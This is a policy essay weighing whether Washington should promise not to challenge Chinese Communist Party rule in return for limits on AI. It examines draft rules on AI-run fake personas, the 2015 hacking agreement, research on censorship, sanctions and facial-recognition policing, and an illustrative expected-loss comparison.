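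American officials usually object to deception in influence operations. In a 2020 speech, Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen said that malign foreign influence is often "disguised propaganda" and that it also includes hacking and pressure on influential people. In a 2019 essay, *Rules of the Cyber Road for America and Russia*, the political scientist Joseph Nye proposed a rule against deception that would let governments keep broadcasting openly, including propaganda, but not run fake accounts or dump stolen emails. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Nye made deception the test because a deceived audience has not freely chosen to be persuaded. He acknowledged that Washington had failed this test during the Cold War, when it secretly paid for foreign publications and political parties.

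Both approaches would prohibit a government from secretly spreading lies. They differ on the CIA's material, which was supposedly true but came from invented people, and on an American broadcast that openly calls for free elections in China. Nye would prohibit the CIA campaign and allow the broadcast. The Code would prohibit either one if it aimed to undermine China's stability.

### Russia's offers of mutual non-interference

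The United States has turned down a broad pledge of this kind from Russia. On 17 July 2017, eight months after a US presidential election in which Russian agents had leaked stolen Democratic Party emails and run fake American social media accounts, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov brought the State Department a written proposal that neither country should meddle in the other's domestic politics.

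Goldsmith (2017), in *On the Russian Proposal for Mutual Noninterference in Domestic Politics*, quotes an American official's main objection: "We would have to give up democracy promotion in Russia". The American Interest (2017) rejected the exchange as unequal, because the sums and recipients of American grants for fair elections had been listed on websites, whereas the Russians had stolen private correspondence. Russia repeated the offer in June 2018, and the United States refused again shortly before Trump met Vladimir Putin in Helsinki, according to TASS's *US avoids re-committing to non-interference in Russia’s internal affairs*.

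Putin made the proposal himself in September 2020, less than six weeks before the American presidential election, asking for an exchange of "guarantees of non-intervention" in internal affairs, including elections. BuzzFeed News' *Putin Asked Trump For A Mutual Ban On Election Interference* reports that a White House official replied that Russia could begin by ending the interference already under way. Laura Rosenberger, who directed an American group that tracks such operations, called the offer a trap because it would also end support for Russian democratic activists.

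In *Russia Wants a Deal with the United States on Cyber Issues*, Grigsby adds a practical reason for refusing. The Kremlin apparently believed that the CIA was behind the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak of documents about offshore companies, and that the White House could have journalists fired. If an American newspaper exposed corruption around Putin, he would accuse Washington of breaking the agreement. Chinese leaders might well do the same, since they control their own press and tend to blame criticism on foreign governments.

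Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, was less sure that refusal was wise. He thought a trade was worth exploring because Americans had failed for years to defend their networks or deter attacks on them. In his view, the most plausible US concession was the internet freedom programme, which includes tools for getting around censorship. He admitted that giving this up would be a huge sacrifice, and that the two sides might be unable to define interference or check for it.

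*US-Russian Non-Interference Pact* (Saradzhyan, 2020) proposes a pact limited to governments and those they pay. It would cover, for example, stealing and publishing compromising material or hacking vote counts. It would leave out news organisations and campaign groups, because restricting them would violate free speech. Roosevelt's 1933 non-interference promise to the Soviet Union had a similar limit, but Moscow still complained about private American critics.

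Beijing has less to offer in such a trade than Moscow had. Nye judged that China had not tried to disrupt American politics as much as Russia had, and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 drew almost no audience. If Washington gave up democracy promotion in China, it would be making the concession it refused Moscow in return for relief from a smaller problem. The problem could grow if Chinese operators began to hold millions of conversations like those Hackenburg and colleagues tested. The researchers cite reports that some covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations.

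### Three draft rules

Negotiators could choose among at least three rules, which differ greatly in how much they would protect party rule:

- **Persona rule:** neither government will use AI to pose as a person or an independent organisation in order to influence people in the other country, or knowingly support anyone who does.
- **Election rule:** neither government will use AI to interfere in the other country's elections or the selection of its leaders.
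- **Political-system rule:** neither government will produce, fund or permit AI content that undermines the other country's political system.

The table applies them to four cases. Radio Free Asia, which Congress funds to bring uncensored news to countries including China, uses AI to translate an interview with an exile who wants party rule to end. An American agency runs a network of fake accounts that use AI to pose as discontented Shanghai residents. An American-funded tool uses AI to disguise internet traffic so people in China can reach blocked websites. An American company's chatbot tells a Chinese user that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

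| Case | Persona rule | Election rule | Political-system rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio Free Asia interview | Allowed | Allowed, unless open reporting counts as interference | Banned |
| Fake-account network | Banned | Banned if it targets the choice of leaders | Banned |
| Circumvention tool | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed, as it carries content but makes none |
| Chatbot on Tiananmen | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if Beijing considers the answer subversive |

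#### The persona rule

This rule would protect the party against only one American method of attack. It would prohibit the United States from using AI to run the fake personas in a new version of the CIA's 2019 campaign. American officials could still say under their own names that the party has no right to rule, and Congress could still fund exiles who agree.

The rule still needs careful drafting. If it covered only personas run by AI, a government could hire people to run the accounts and use AI to plan the campaign, much as the Chinese official tried to do. It would work better as a ban on all fake identities run by a state, whether people or machines write the posts. The words "knowingly support" matter because private contractors do some of this work. The rule should cover only governments and their agents, since a Chinese citizen who criticises the party under a false name may be trying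 to stay out of prison.

A ban on false identities would affect the two countries differently. Chinese state media can openly reach Americans on American platforms, but Chinese censors block Radio Free Asia, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Censors can easily stop an American message that names its sender, whereas a disguised one may get through for a while. A supporter of the CIA campaign could therefore object that only governments whose broadcasts get through can do without disguise. This is a serious objection to Nye's distinction, but a weaker one if people in China can use circumvention tools to find open sources. American negotiators would have to ensure that the ban did not extend to disguised internet traffic.

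Beijing might also think the rule offers it too little. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. An American chatbot that identified itself as AI might therefore argue against one-party rule about as effectively as a disguised one, if Chinese users could reach it.

#### The election rule

Unlike Americans, who elect their leaders in public on a known date, the Communist Party chooses China's leaders in private and announces the result at a congress. The next congress is due in 2027. Outsiders can influence the choice mainly by publishing information about the contenders. In 2012, a year of leadership change in China, Bloomberg reported on the wealth of Xi's extended family and The New York Times on that of Premier Wen Jiabao's relatives. Chinese censors blocked both organisations' websites. If Radio Free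 Asia used AI to translate a similar investigation in 2027, the Chinese government would probably call it interference, and the US government would disagree because it would consider the work journalism.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by prohibiting specific acts, such as tampering with votes or using AI to fabricate evidence about a political contender. A fake video of a Politburo member or an American senator taking a bribe would then break the rule, but releasing a genuine bank record that exposed either of them would not.

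The phrase "selection of its leaders" would still treat a closed party congress much like a public vote. Washington already deals with whoever the congress chooses, so the phrase would add little to diplomatic recognition, but Chinese newspapers could present it as American respect for the party's procedures. If negotiators left it out, Beijing would get almost nothing from the rule, because China holds no competitive national elections. Taiwan would cause another dispute, because Washington would want the rule to cover Taiwanese elections, and Beijing could not treat them as another country's without abandoning its claim to the island.

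#### The political-system rule

Beijing would gain most from this rule, because it would apply even to accurate content. The exile's interview and the answer about Tiananmen could both be true and still undermine the party's standing. The rule's text would therefore guarantee party rule. It would also cover far more than its limitation to AI suggests, because news organisations and governments increasingly use AI to translate, edit and distribute what they publish. A ban on subversive "AI content" could soon cover most of what Washington says to Chinese audiences.

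The word "permit" extends the rule to private companies. American courts would almost certainly block a government order for a company to suppress a true answer about Tiananmen, because the Constitution protects such speech. If negotiators removed the word, a company's chatbot could answer, but the rule would still silence Radio Free Asia. Companies might also censor themselves to gain access to a market. Wong and Fedasiuk note that Google ran a self-censored search engine in China from 2006 and withdrew in 2010. They think AI companies would find self-censorship harder, because a chatbot's answers are much less predictable than a list of links.

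The rule would also formally restrict Beijing, since Chinese state media often argue that American democracy is failing. But Americans hear the same argument from one another every day, so removing it from Chinese broadcasts would do little for the American political system. The Communist Party depends much more on suppressing rival accounts of its rule. Uncensored news may or may not change Chinese opinion much, but Beijing's spending on censorship suggests that it would value the American promise.

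### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have once before agreed to ban one kind of hacking while leaving similar kinds alone. On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying. That year American officials had discovered the theft of some 21 million people's records from the US Office of Personnel Management and attributed it to China. The agreement did not cover that theft, because the thieves were apparently after intelligence.

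Obama made no promise about China's political system in return. At the press conference where he announced the agreement, with Xi beside him, he criticised restrictions on Chinese journalists, lawyers and campaign groups. Pressure may have done more than courtesy to get the agreement. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions.

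At first the agreement seemed to help reduce Chinese hacking, which was already falling. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and publicity about earlier hacks. Some of the remaining hackers may also have become better at hiding. Kimberly Marten of Columbia University told BuzzFeed News in 2017 that experts now agreed the deal had brought "at least some positive benefit".

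American officials had largely lost confidence in the agreement by the end of 2018. The Office of the US Trade Representative concluded in March that China was still hacking American companies for commercial information. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their clients, and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less goodwill to protect.

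The agreement therefore provides moderate support for narrow rules. Two governments that distrusted each other defined one prohibited act without settling their political differences. China's conduct probably improved for two or three years, but the text alone did not sustain that improvement once relations soured.

In one respect, a ban on fake personas would be easier to apply than the 2015 agreement. To prove a breach of that agreement, investigators had to show why a hacker had stolen a file, since the same aircraft engine design might interest an air force or a manufacturer. With a fake persona, they would need to show only that a state was behind it. Fake personas are also harder to hide than theft because they need an audience.

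Tracing the persona to a government would still be hard. OpenAI learned about the "cyber special operations" because an official described them to ChatGPT. In the data centre campaign, it could identify a probable contractor but not a government order. Operators could also avoid American companies by running a downloadable Chinese model on their own computers. If investigators then found fewer accounts, the reason might be either compliance or better concealment, as with the drop in FireEye's figures.

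Nye proposes accepting imprecise rules and creating a process for complaints. Each government would state what it would not do, and officials would meet when one side thought the other had broken its commitments. In the case of the false obituary, American officials could present the accounts they had traced, ask Beijing to shut down the operation behind them, and impose sanctions if it did not. The US government would have to accept similar complaints about the CIA, though it would be reluctant to discuss them.

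A breach of the persona rule would seldom be a disaster for either country. If Beijing cheated, Americans would see more fake accounts, and Washington could stop following the rule itself within days. Neither side's survival would depend on the other's honesty, so Beijing would have little reason to insist on a promise about party rule before signing.

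## What American pressure on party rule achieves

If Washington promised to leave party rule alone, it would lose only what its challenges to the party would otherwise have achieved. Those challenges take six main forms, and a president cannot give all of them up on his own.

| Instrument | How it might weaken the party | Who could give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Official criticism | Tells Chinese people that others reject the party's claims | The president, for his own officials only |
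| Sanctions on officials | Make it costly to enforce party rule | The president, unless Congress has required them by law |
| Broadcasting | Carries news that censors suppress | Congress supplies the money and the president's appointees run the agency |
| Grants to civil society and exiles | Keep independent groups alive | Congress and the State Department |
| Tools to get around censorship | Let people reach blocked websites | Congress and the agency that funds them, though private companies also sell such tools |
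| Covert action | Turns opinion or officials against the party in secret | The president |

### Official criticism and the 2025 strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) says the administration seeks good relations with other countries without "imposing on them democratic or other social change" that would be foreign to their customs and past. It also sets a "high bar" for intervention but does not rule it out. The strategy is much tougher on friends. It promises strong advocacy for free speech, religious freedom and self-government in countries that "share, or say they share" these principles, and names Europe and the English-speaking world. The document gives no sign that anyone intends to apply "say they share" to China, though an American official could, because China's constitution promises free speech.

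Chatham House's *Trump's new national security strategy* (2025) calls this "the autocrat's exception". CSIS's *The National Security Strategy* predicts that the promises of non-intervention will reassure Beijing, which has long asked for them. The change may outlast Trump. A contributor to a Brookings forum found it hard to imagine Washington returning to an ideological confrontation with China.

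The United States still criticizes China over human rights at times. In June 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio marked the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, and that August the State Department again accused China of genocide in Xinjiang in its annual human rights report. But these subjects rank low among Washington's priorities. Garekar's list of what Washington wanted from Beijing in September 2026 began with Iran and rare earths.

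### Sanctions over Hong Kong and Xinjiang

In 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and the authorities have since used it to imprison many leading democracy activists. Washington responded by sanctioning Chinese and Hong Kong officials. In July 2026 Trump let the national emergency behind some of these sanctions expire. KIRO 7's *US lets Hong Kong emergency declaration lapse, lifting some sanctions* reports that 39 of the 48 people affected remained under sanctions through a separate law, and that the Treasury said the change was meant to avoid duplication. The nine removed from the list include Dong Jingwei, who heads Beijing's national security office in the city, according to The Standard's *US removes nine Hong Kong and mainland officials from sanctions list*.

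China's Commerce Ministry gave a different explanation, saying that Washington was now fulfilling commitments on Hong Kong it had made at trade talks in Madrid in 2025, according to KSAT's *China signals US could restore preferential trade privileges for Hong Kong* (2026). Rubio said only that circumstances had changed, according to Mycroft's *US sanctions on 39 Hong Kong, mainland officials to remain in place* (2026). The Star's *US Democrats rebuke Trump for easing sanctions on Beijing, Hong Kong officials* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress objected to any easing.

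If the ministry is right, Washington eased pressure on people who enforce party rule in exchange for something else it wanted from Beijing. That would come closer to guaranteeing party rule in practice than delaying the router bans and arms sales did. But the deal would have come from trade talks, at a time when the two governments had no official dialogue on AI, and it helped only nine people.

In the same weeks, Washington also added more than 40 Chinese entities to its list of those it links to Uyghur forced labour, which bars their goods from the American market. The Standard's *China targets US firms and drone exports after FCC, Xinjiang actions* reports that Beijing then barred people in China from dealing with six American organisations it accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. One was Human Rights in China, which Chinese students and scientists founded abroad in 1989.

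### Broadcasting after the cuts of 2025

On 14 March 2025 Trump ordered deep cuts at the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and passes money from Congress to Radio Free Asia. Kari Lake, whom he had put in charge, ended the grants to Radio Free Asia and its sister stations, alleging waste and bias against the president. Voice of America put more than 1,000 employees on leave. Radio Free Asia shut down its news operations that October.

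Congress and the courts have since reversed part of this. Trump had asked for $153 million to close the agency, but in February 2026 he signed a spending law that gave it $653 million, about a quarter less than the previous year's $867 million, according to CNA's *Radio Free Asia says it resumes broadcasts to China*. In March a federal judge ordered the agency to undo its cuts. By October 2026 VOA was still broadcasting in only eight languages, down from 49, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* by the campaign group Save VOA. Mandarin is one of the eight, according to ČT24's *Trumpova vláda propustila ředitele Hlasu Ameriky nelegálně, rozhodl soud*. On 30 November journalists and unions told the judge that the agency had still not done enough, according to Brill (2026), *Reporters, Unions Want USAGM To Explain VOA Revival Plan*.

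Radio Free Asia resumed its Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur services in February 2026, but it still works on a small scale. In a statement for its thirtieth anniversary that September, Radio Free Asia (2026) said it had relied on contract workers for the past year and was paying for limited shortwave broadcasts itself because it had no access to the government's transmitters and satellites. It has begun to hire permanent staff under a two-year plan that puts the Mandarin and Korean desks first.

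### Grants, tools and secret operations

The State Department's Human Rights and Democracy Fund used to mainly support dissidents and activists living under dictatorships or in very limited democracies. In 2026 the department committed $176.9 million of the fund's $205 million to 43 grants for causes close to Trump's movement, many of them in Europe, Africa and Latin America, according to El Español's *EEUU desvía 177 M de ayuda humanitaria a financiar grupos ultraconservadores* (2026). *Afrikaner and Right-Wing European Groups Would Gain From Trump’s New Human Rights* (Barry-Jester and Lerner, 2026) reports that one programme offered $4.9 million to develop "civilizational self-confidence in Europe".

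The largest grant, however, gives $40 million to a consortium led by the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which in 2022 helped publish leaked police files from the Xinjiang camps. Some of that money could well pay for work against the Chinese Communist Party.

The National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation funded by Congress, also survived. It sued for its 2026 allocation of $315 million and dropped its request for an injunction when part of the money arrived in March, according to Poulson's *Congress's political action arm drops call for injunction against Trump admin*, a newsletter post hostile to the endowment. People's Daily Online's *NED report reveals US funding for ideological influence campaigns abroad* (2026), which accuses the endowment of subverting foreign governments, puts its 2025 spending on China at a little over $13 million, which is about one cent for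 each person in China.

Congress gives more to Tibetans. Tibetan Review's *VOA, RFA to be back in business* (2026) lists $23 million for 2026, including $5 million to strengthen the exile administration in India. That administration asks for Tibetan autonomy within China, so supporting it challenges how the party rules Tibet more than the party's right to rule China.

The Open Technology Fund, which pays for software that gets around censorship, receives its money through USAGM and sued in March 2025 when the agency cancelled its grant. Its income therefore depends on the same struggle between Congress and the administration. Outsiders do not know whether the CIA's covert 2019 campaign ever ended. In May 2025 the CIA published Mandarin videos inviting disillusioned party officials to make contact, but their purpose was to recruit spies.

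### What happens when people can get foreign news

Yuyu Chen and David Yang ran the best experiment on Chinese censorship (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019). Beginning in late 2015, they followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months. They gave some students free software that opened the uncensored internet. They also encouraged some to read foreign news by sending newsletters and paying small rewards for correct quiz answers, which could be found on blocked sites such as the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Other students served as a comparison group.

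Access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received the software never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked news sites. Students who also received the encouragement kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and they were more willing to pay for access when the free period ended. They knew more about censored events, trusted the Chinese government less, and expected slower economic growth. More of them also planned to leave the country.

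Chen and Yang then asked whether the news spread. A student whose roommate knew the answer to a question about censored news was about 13 percentage points more likely to know it too. This effect is small in a country where few people look for such news. They calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more citizens received free access to the uncensored internet.

The study measured the beliefs and plans of young, well-educated students, not whether any of them would organise against the party. It is still relevant to American policy, because a tool that opens blocked sites will do little unless something also draws readers to them. Much of the news in the experiment came from a private newspaper, The New York Times, and a pledge by the US government would not stop it from publishing. Mandarin readers might therefore lose little if Radio Free Asia closed for good. Uyghur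 and Tibetan readers would lose far more, since no commercial newspaper serves them on that scale.

Foreign media can even help a dictatorship. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller studied East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but those around Dresden could not, because the signal did not reach the Elbe valley. This allowed them to compare otherwise similar people, using surveys that an East German research institute had carried out in 1988 and 1989 and kept secret. People who watched West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. Kern and Hainmueller think this was because spending evenings with Western films and serials made life under communism easier to bear. Applications to emigrate were also more common where people could not watch.

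Kern returned to the subject in a 2011 article, comparing how protest spread in 1989 in East German counties with and without West German television. He found no evidence that the broadcasts made protest spread faster or further. But the wider public had known about the West for decades, so studying a few districts without a signal can't show what would have happened if nobody had ever seen Western television.

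### Radio, sanctions and criticism

R. Eugene Parta, who directed audience research for Radio Liberty, estimated in *Discovering the Hidden Listener* (2007) that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to Western radio in a typical week. His team could not survey people inside the country, so it interviewed more than 50,000 Soviet travellers abroad and adjusted the results because travellers were more urban and educated than other citizens. Moscow spent heavily on jamming the broadcasts, which suggests that Soviet leaders feared them. But the audience's size and the spending on jamming don't show how many listeners turned against the system because of what they heard.

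Broadcasts could also do harm. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, some Radio Free Europe programmes gave the rebels tactical advice and led listeners to think Western help might come. None came, and Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians.

Research on sanctions gives Washington little reason to expect much from them in China. Nikolay Marinov found in a 2005 study of 136 countries that economic sanctions made leaders more likely to lose office. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found in *Dealing with Tyranny* (2010) that sanctions endangered personal rulers, who depend on foreign money to pay their supporters, but that single-party governments usually survived by raising more tax and spending more on loyalty and repression. China is ruled by a single party and has a huge tax base and an economy far larger than those in the study. Although Xi has made the system more personal, he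 does not depend on foreign aid.

American sanctions on Chinese officials are also much milder than the trade embargoes in these studies. Carrie Lam, then Hong Kong's leader, said in 2020 that she kept piles of cash at home because no bank would serve her, but she went on enforcing the security law.

American criticism of the party may backfire. In *Hostile Forces* (2022), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argues that the party chooses which foreign attacks on its human rights record to publicise, and favours those it can present as a rival's attempt to hurt China. His surveys suggest that hearing such criticism from the United States can make Chinese people less critical of their own government. An American president who stopped denouncing the party might therefore deprive it of useful propaganda.

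### Crises

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary times. A person with a steady job may have no interest in blocked news until soldiers appear in the street or a disease closes the city.

William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied the effects of a sudden block in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018). In September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Chinese censors blocked Instagram. Millions of people who had been using it for ordinary photographs looked for ways around the block. Once they had software to get past it, many also joined Twitter and Facebook and read about political subjects that the censors had hidden for years. In 2022, Keng-Chi Chang and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the first months of Covid-19, when people in China got past the censors to learn about the disease and then read about other forbidden subjects.

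Demand for uncensored news, which Chen and Yang found to be very low among the students they studied, can rise within days. A government can't build a broadcaster or distribute software that fast. If Washington gave up its broadcasts and software during quiet years, when they seemed useless, it would not have them in a crisis.

In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and some in Shanghai called for Xi and the party to step down. Li Ying, a Chinese artist living in Italy, collected their videos and posted them on Twitter, where people in China with software to get around censorship could see protests in other cities. Beijing dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. This supports the case for keeping such software available, but Li was a private individual, and the party stayed in power even though the protesters won a change of policy.

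The 1989 protests, the party's most dangerous crisis since Mao's death, suggest that American presidents hold back even when they have not promised to respect party rule. That spring, many students in Beijing relied on VOA for news of their movement. After declaring martial law, the government jammed VOA's Mandarin broadcasts and later expelled one of its correspondents. President George H. W. Bush, who had made no such promise, condemned the killing of protesters and suspended arms sales. But within a month he secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing to preserve the relationship rather than exploit the crisis.

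A pledge that bound only the president's own conduct would therefore have changed little in 1989, but one that also silenced VOA would have taken away the students' best source of news. In an AI agreement, a promise not to seek regime change would likewise leave broadcasts and software in place, while a broad promise of non-interference might not.

A made-up example shows how much depends on these rare events. Suppose a crisis that could end party rule comes once in 30 years, and American news and tools raise the chance of the party's fall in such a crisis from 20% to 22%. Giving them up would lower the party's chance of falling by an average of about 0.07 percentage points a year. If they raised the chance to 30% instead, the reduction would be about 0.33 points a year. Researchers cannot determine which figure is closer to the truth, because China has had only one such crisis since the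 1970s and the party survived it.

A pledge could also do the most harm after years of working well. If Chinese soldiers fired on crowds again, Congress and the public would demand that the president support the protesters. He would have to stay silent or break his word, and breaking it could end the AI agreement when frightened party leaders already suspected an American plot.

The evidence suggests that American pressure on party rule achieves little in normal years. The evidence on crises is thin, but it points the other way. Party leaders may know of weaknesses that foreign researchers cannot measure, or they may be too fearful. If they are too fearful, they would value an American promise more than Washington would lose by making it, which is the best reason to offer one in return for real limits on AI.

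### Chinese dissidents and exiles

Chinese opponents of the party have disagreed about how Washington should treat it. In 2000 Congress debated whether to give China normal trading terms permanently. Wei Jingsheng, who had spent most of two decades in prison for demanding democracy, campaigned against the bill from exile because it would remove a means of pressure. Bao Tong, a former senior party official who had gone to prison after 1989, supported it from Beijing, as did the journalist Dai Qing. They hoped that trade and foreign contact would loosen the party's control.

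Some exiles still favour foreign pressure on the party. The blind legal activist Chen Guangcheng, who escaped from house arrest to the American embassy in 2012, told the Republican convention in 2020 that the United States must lead other democracies in stopping the party's aggression. The lawyer Teng Biao also wants Western governments to press Beijing much harder on human rights, but he has criticised fellow dissidents who put their faith in Trump. Uyghur groups campaigned for the 2021 law against goods made with forced labour. All of them would probably see an American promise to accept party rule as a betrayal.

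Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in a Chinese prison, gave governments of any kind a smaller role in political change. In a 2006 essay, he argued that Chinese citizens should change the regime by changing society, through countless small acts of independence. Someone who shares his view might care much less about what an American president says of the party's legitimacy than about whether people in China can still read uncensored news.

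American support can also burden the people it is meant to help, because the party describes its critics as tools of "foreign forces". When a man warned protesters in Beijing about foreign forces in November 2022, one asked whether he meant Marx and Engels. Another pointed out that they could not even get on to foreign websites.

Friendly relations may help prisoners. Beijing released Wei to the United States in November 1997, soon after President Jiang Zemin's state visit, and the student leader Wang Dan in April 1998, shortly before President Clinton went to China. In July 2026 it freed the pastor of a well-known underground church after Trump had raised his case with Xi, KSAT reports. These releases matter a great deal to the prisoners and their families, but they do not threaten party rule. Sending Wei and Wang abroad may have helped the party by removing two of its best-known opponents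 from China.

Critics of the party who still live in China risk prison if they say what they want from Washington, so nobody can poll them on whether an AI agreement would be worth an American pledge. Exiles can speak freely, but they are not a fair sample of the party's critics.

### What Beijing has received for nothing

Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Global Times, called the 2025 cuts to US broadcasting "such great news", according to The Independent's *Radio Free Asia resumes China broadcasts after Congress restores funding*. Beijing had made no concessions in return for them. Trump ordered the cuts more than a year before he and Xi agreed to talk about AI, and his officials justified them with domestic complaints about waste and bias. The State Department also redirected its grants for its own political reasons. If American negotiators had hoped to offer cuts to Voice of America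 in exchange for Chinese limits on AI, much of what they could offer had already been cut.

American negotiators could still offer to make the cuts last. Radio Free Asia is rebuilding, and Sarah Rogers, Trump's nominee to run the U.S. Agency for Global Media, has said that Asia would remain a priority, according to The Star's *Trump nominee vows to sharpen US media challenge to China* (2026). Beijing might therefore give something in return for a promise that neither this president nor the next would restore what Washington has cut.

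Trump would have trouble making that promise convincing. He asked Congress for money to close the agency, and Congress instead gave it more than four times that amount to stay open. But his appointees then ran VOA in only eight languages for most of the year, despite the money and a court order. A president could therefore keep much of such a promise to Beijing by neglecting the agency, for as long as he was in office.

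## How to weigh catastrophe against entrenched party rule

Washington would give up little in most years by promising to leave party rule alone, but the promise might help the party survive a crisis that would otherwise end its rule. If the promise also secured a real limit on AI, it might help prevent a catastrophe. Weighing catastrophe against continued party rule requires some idea of how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be, and how much an agreement would affect it.

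Entrenchment means that a ruler's or party's hold on power has become very hard to end. AI could entrench the Communist Party even if the US and China never sign an agreement, so only any entrenchment that an agreement adds should count against it.

### Facial recognition and protest

Chinese police have bought facial recognition systems for more than a decade, and their purchases provide the best evidence that AI helps the party keep control. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts.

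They first looked at how police responded to unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure normally varies, local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. On days with protests somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether unrest also broke out in a given prefecture, so they could check whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where police already owned more AI.

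An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of facial recognition cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, nor did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the police systems themselves reduced unrest, rather than some general advantage of the places that could afford them.

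The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and its simplest version is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Police with better surveillance might also have kept some protests out of the news, which would make the technology look more effective than it was. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity, so underreporting probably doesn't explain the whole effect. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

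Their data also cover mostly local unrest, not a national crisis. After years of such purchases, the police failed to prevent the Covid protests of November 2022. The next month, The New York Times reported that police had used phone data and facial recognition to track down protesters. Surveillance may therefore be better at deterring people from protesting again than at preventing a first protest.

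Two years after winning a police contract that followed local unrest, companies had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. In a later paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years when they had domestic unrest.

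### Soldiers and police who can refuse

Facial recognition identifies protesters, but a ruler still needs people to arrest or shoot them. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead it into Beijing against the demonstrators. The party found other commanders. But in August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament.

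Armed machines would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to. Chinese police are still far from relying on such machines, but Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks.

The commitment on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit could therefore matter inside China. If it kept human officers in charge of armed drones, those officers could still refuse to fire on a crowd. But Bessent spoke of military decisions, and the police do most of the repression in China.

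### Whether a race or an agreement entrenches the party more

An AI race would give the party reasons to tighten its control. Officials could take over the leading laboratories in the name of national security and treat anyone who criticised the programme as an American agent. A race would also give the police better surveillance tools sooner. Today's systems can match a face to a name. More capable ones might read everyone's messages and pick out the people most likely to organise a strike.

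Anthropic wants to deny the party those tools by keeping the United States ahead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) warned that AI would soon be powerful enough to let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises the paper's two scenarios. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese laboratories almost catch up and Beijing expands AI surveillance.

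Chip controls can affect only future tools. The police bought the systems studied in *AI-tocracy* between 2013 and 2019, before Washington restricted advanced chips in 2022, and those systems already worked. Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the policy it recommends.

A verified halt would deny the party more capable surveillance without requiring an American lead in AI. But it would also give the party new registers of chips and researchers, and years to install the AI it already had. Freezing both sides would also remove any chance that an American lead might one day bring the party down.

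Researchers have not measured which of these effects is larger. A strict agreement could raise or lower the chance of entrenchment, while a channel for reporting AI incidents would probably leave it almost unchanged.

### Comparing the losses

The comparison can be put in a formula. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe and C the loss it would cause. Let q be the chance that party rule becomes entrenched if there is no catastrophe, and E the loss from that. The expected loss is

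pC + (1 − p)qE.

The second part includes (1 − p) because party rule can become entrenched only if the catastrophe does not happen.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. C is 1, so E is measured relative to the loss from a catastrophe. In this example, an agreement cuts p from 10% to 7%, q is 30% without an agreement, and E is 0.5. The expected loss without the agreement is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.235. With the agreement, it falls to about 0.21 if q stays at 30%. If the agreement also helps the party, q rises, and the benefit disappears once q reaches about 35.5%.

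The table gives this limit for three values of E. The last column is for an agreement that achieves much less than its supporters hope.

| Loss from entrenched rule (E) | Agreement worth making while q is below, if p falls to 7% | The same limit if p falls only to 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 61% | About 41% |
| 0.5 | About 35.5% | About 32% |
| 1 | About 32% | About 31% |

If E is 0.1, the agreement could double the chance of entrenchment and still be worth making. If E is 1, raising that chance by just over two percentage points would cancel the agreement's benefit. Two people who agree on how much safer an agreement would make the world and how much it would help the party could therefore still disagree about signing it. If a race would entrench the party more than an agreement would, both should favor signing at any value of E in the table.

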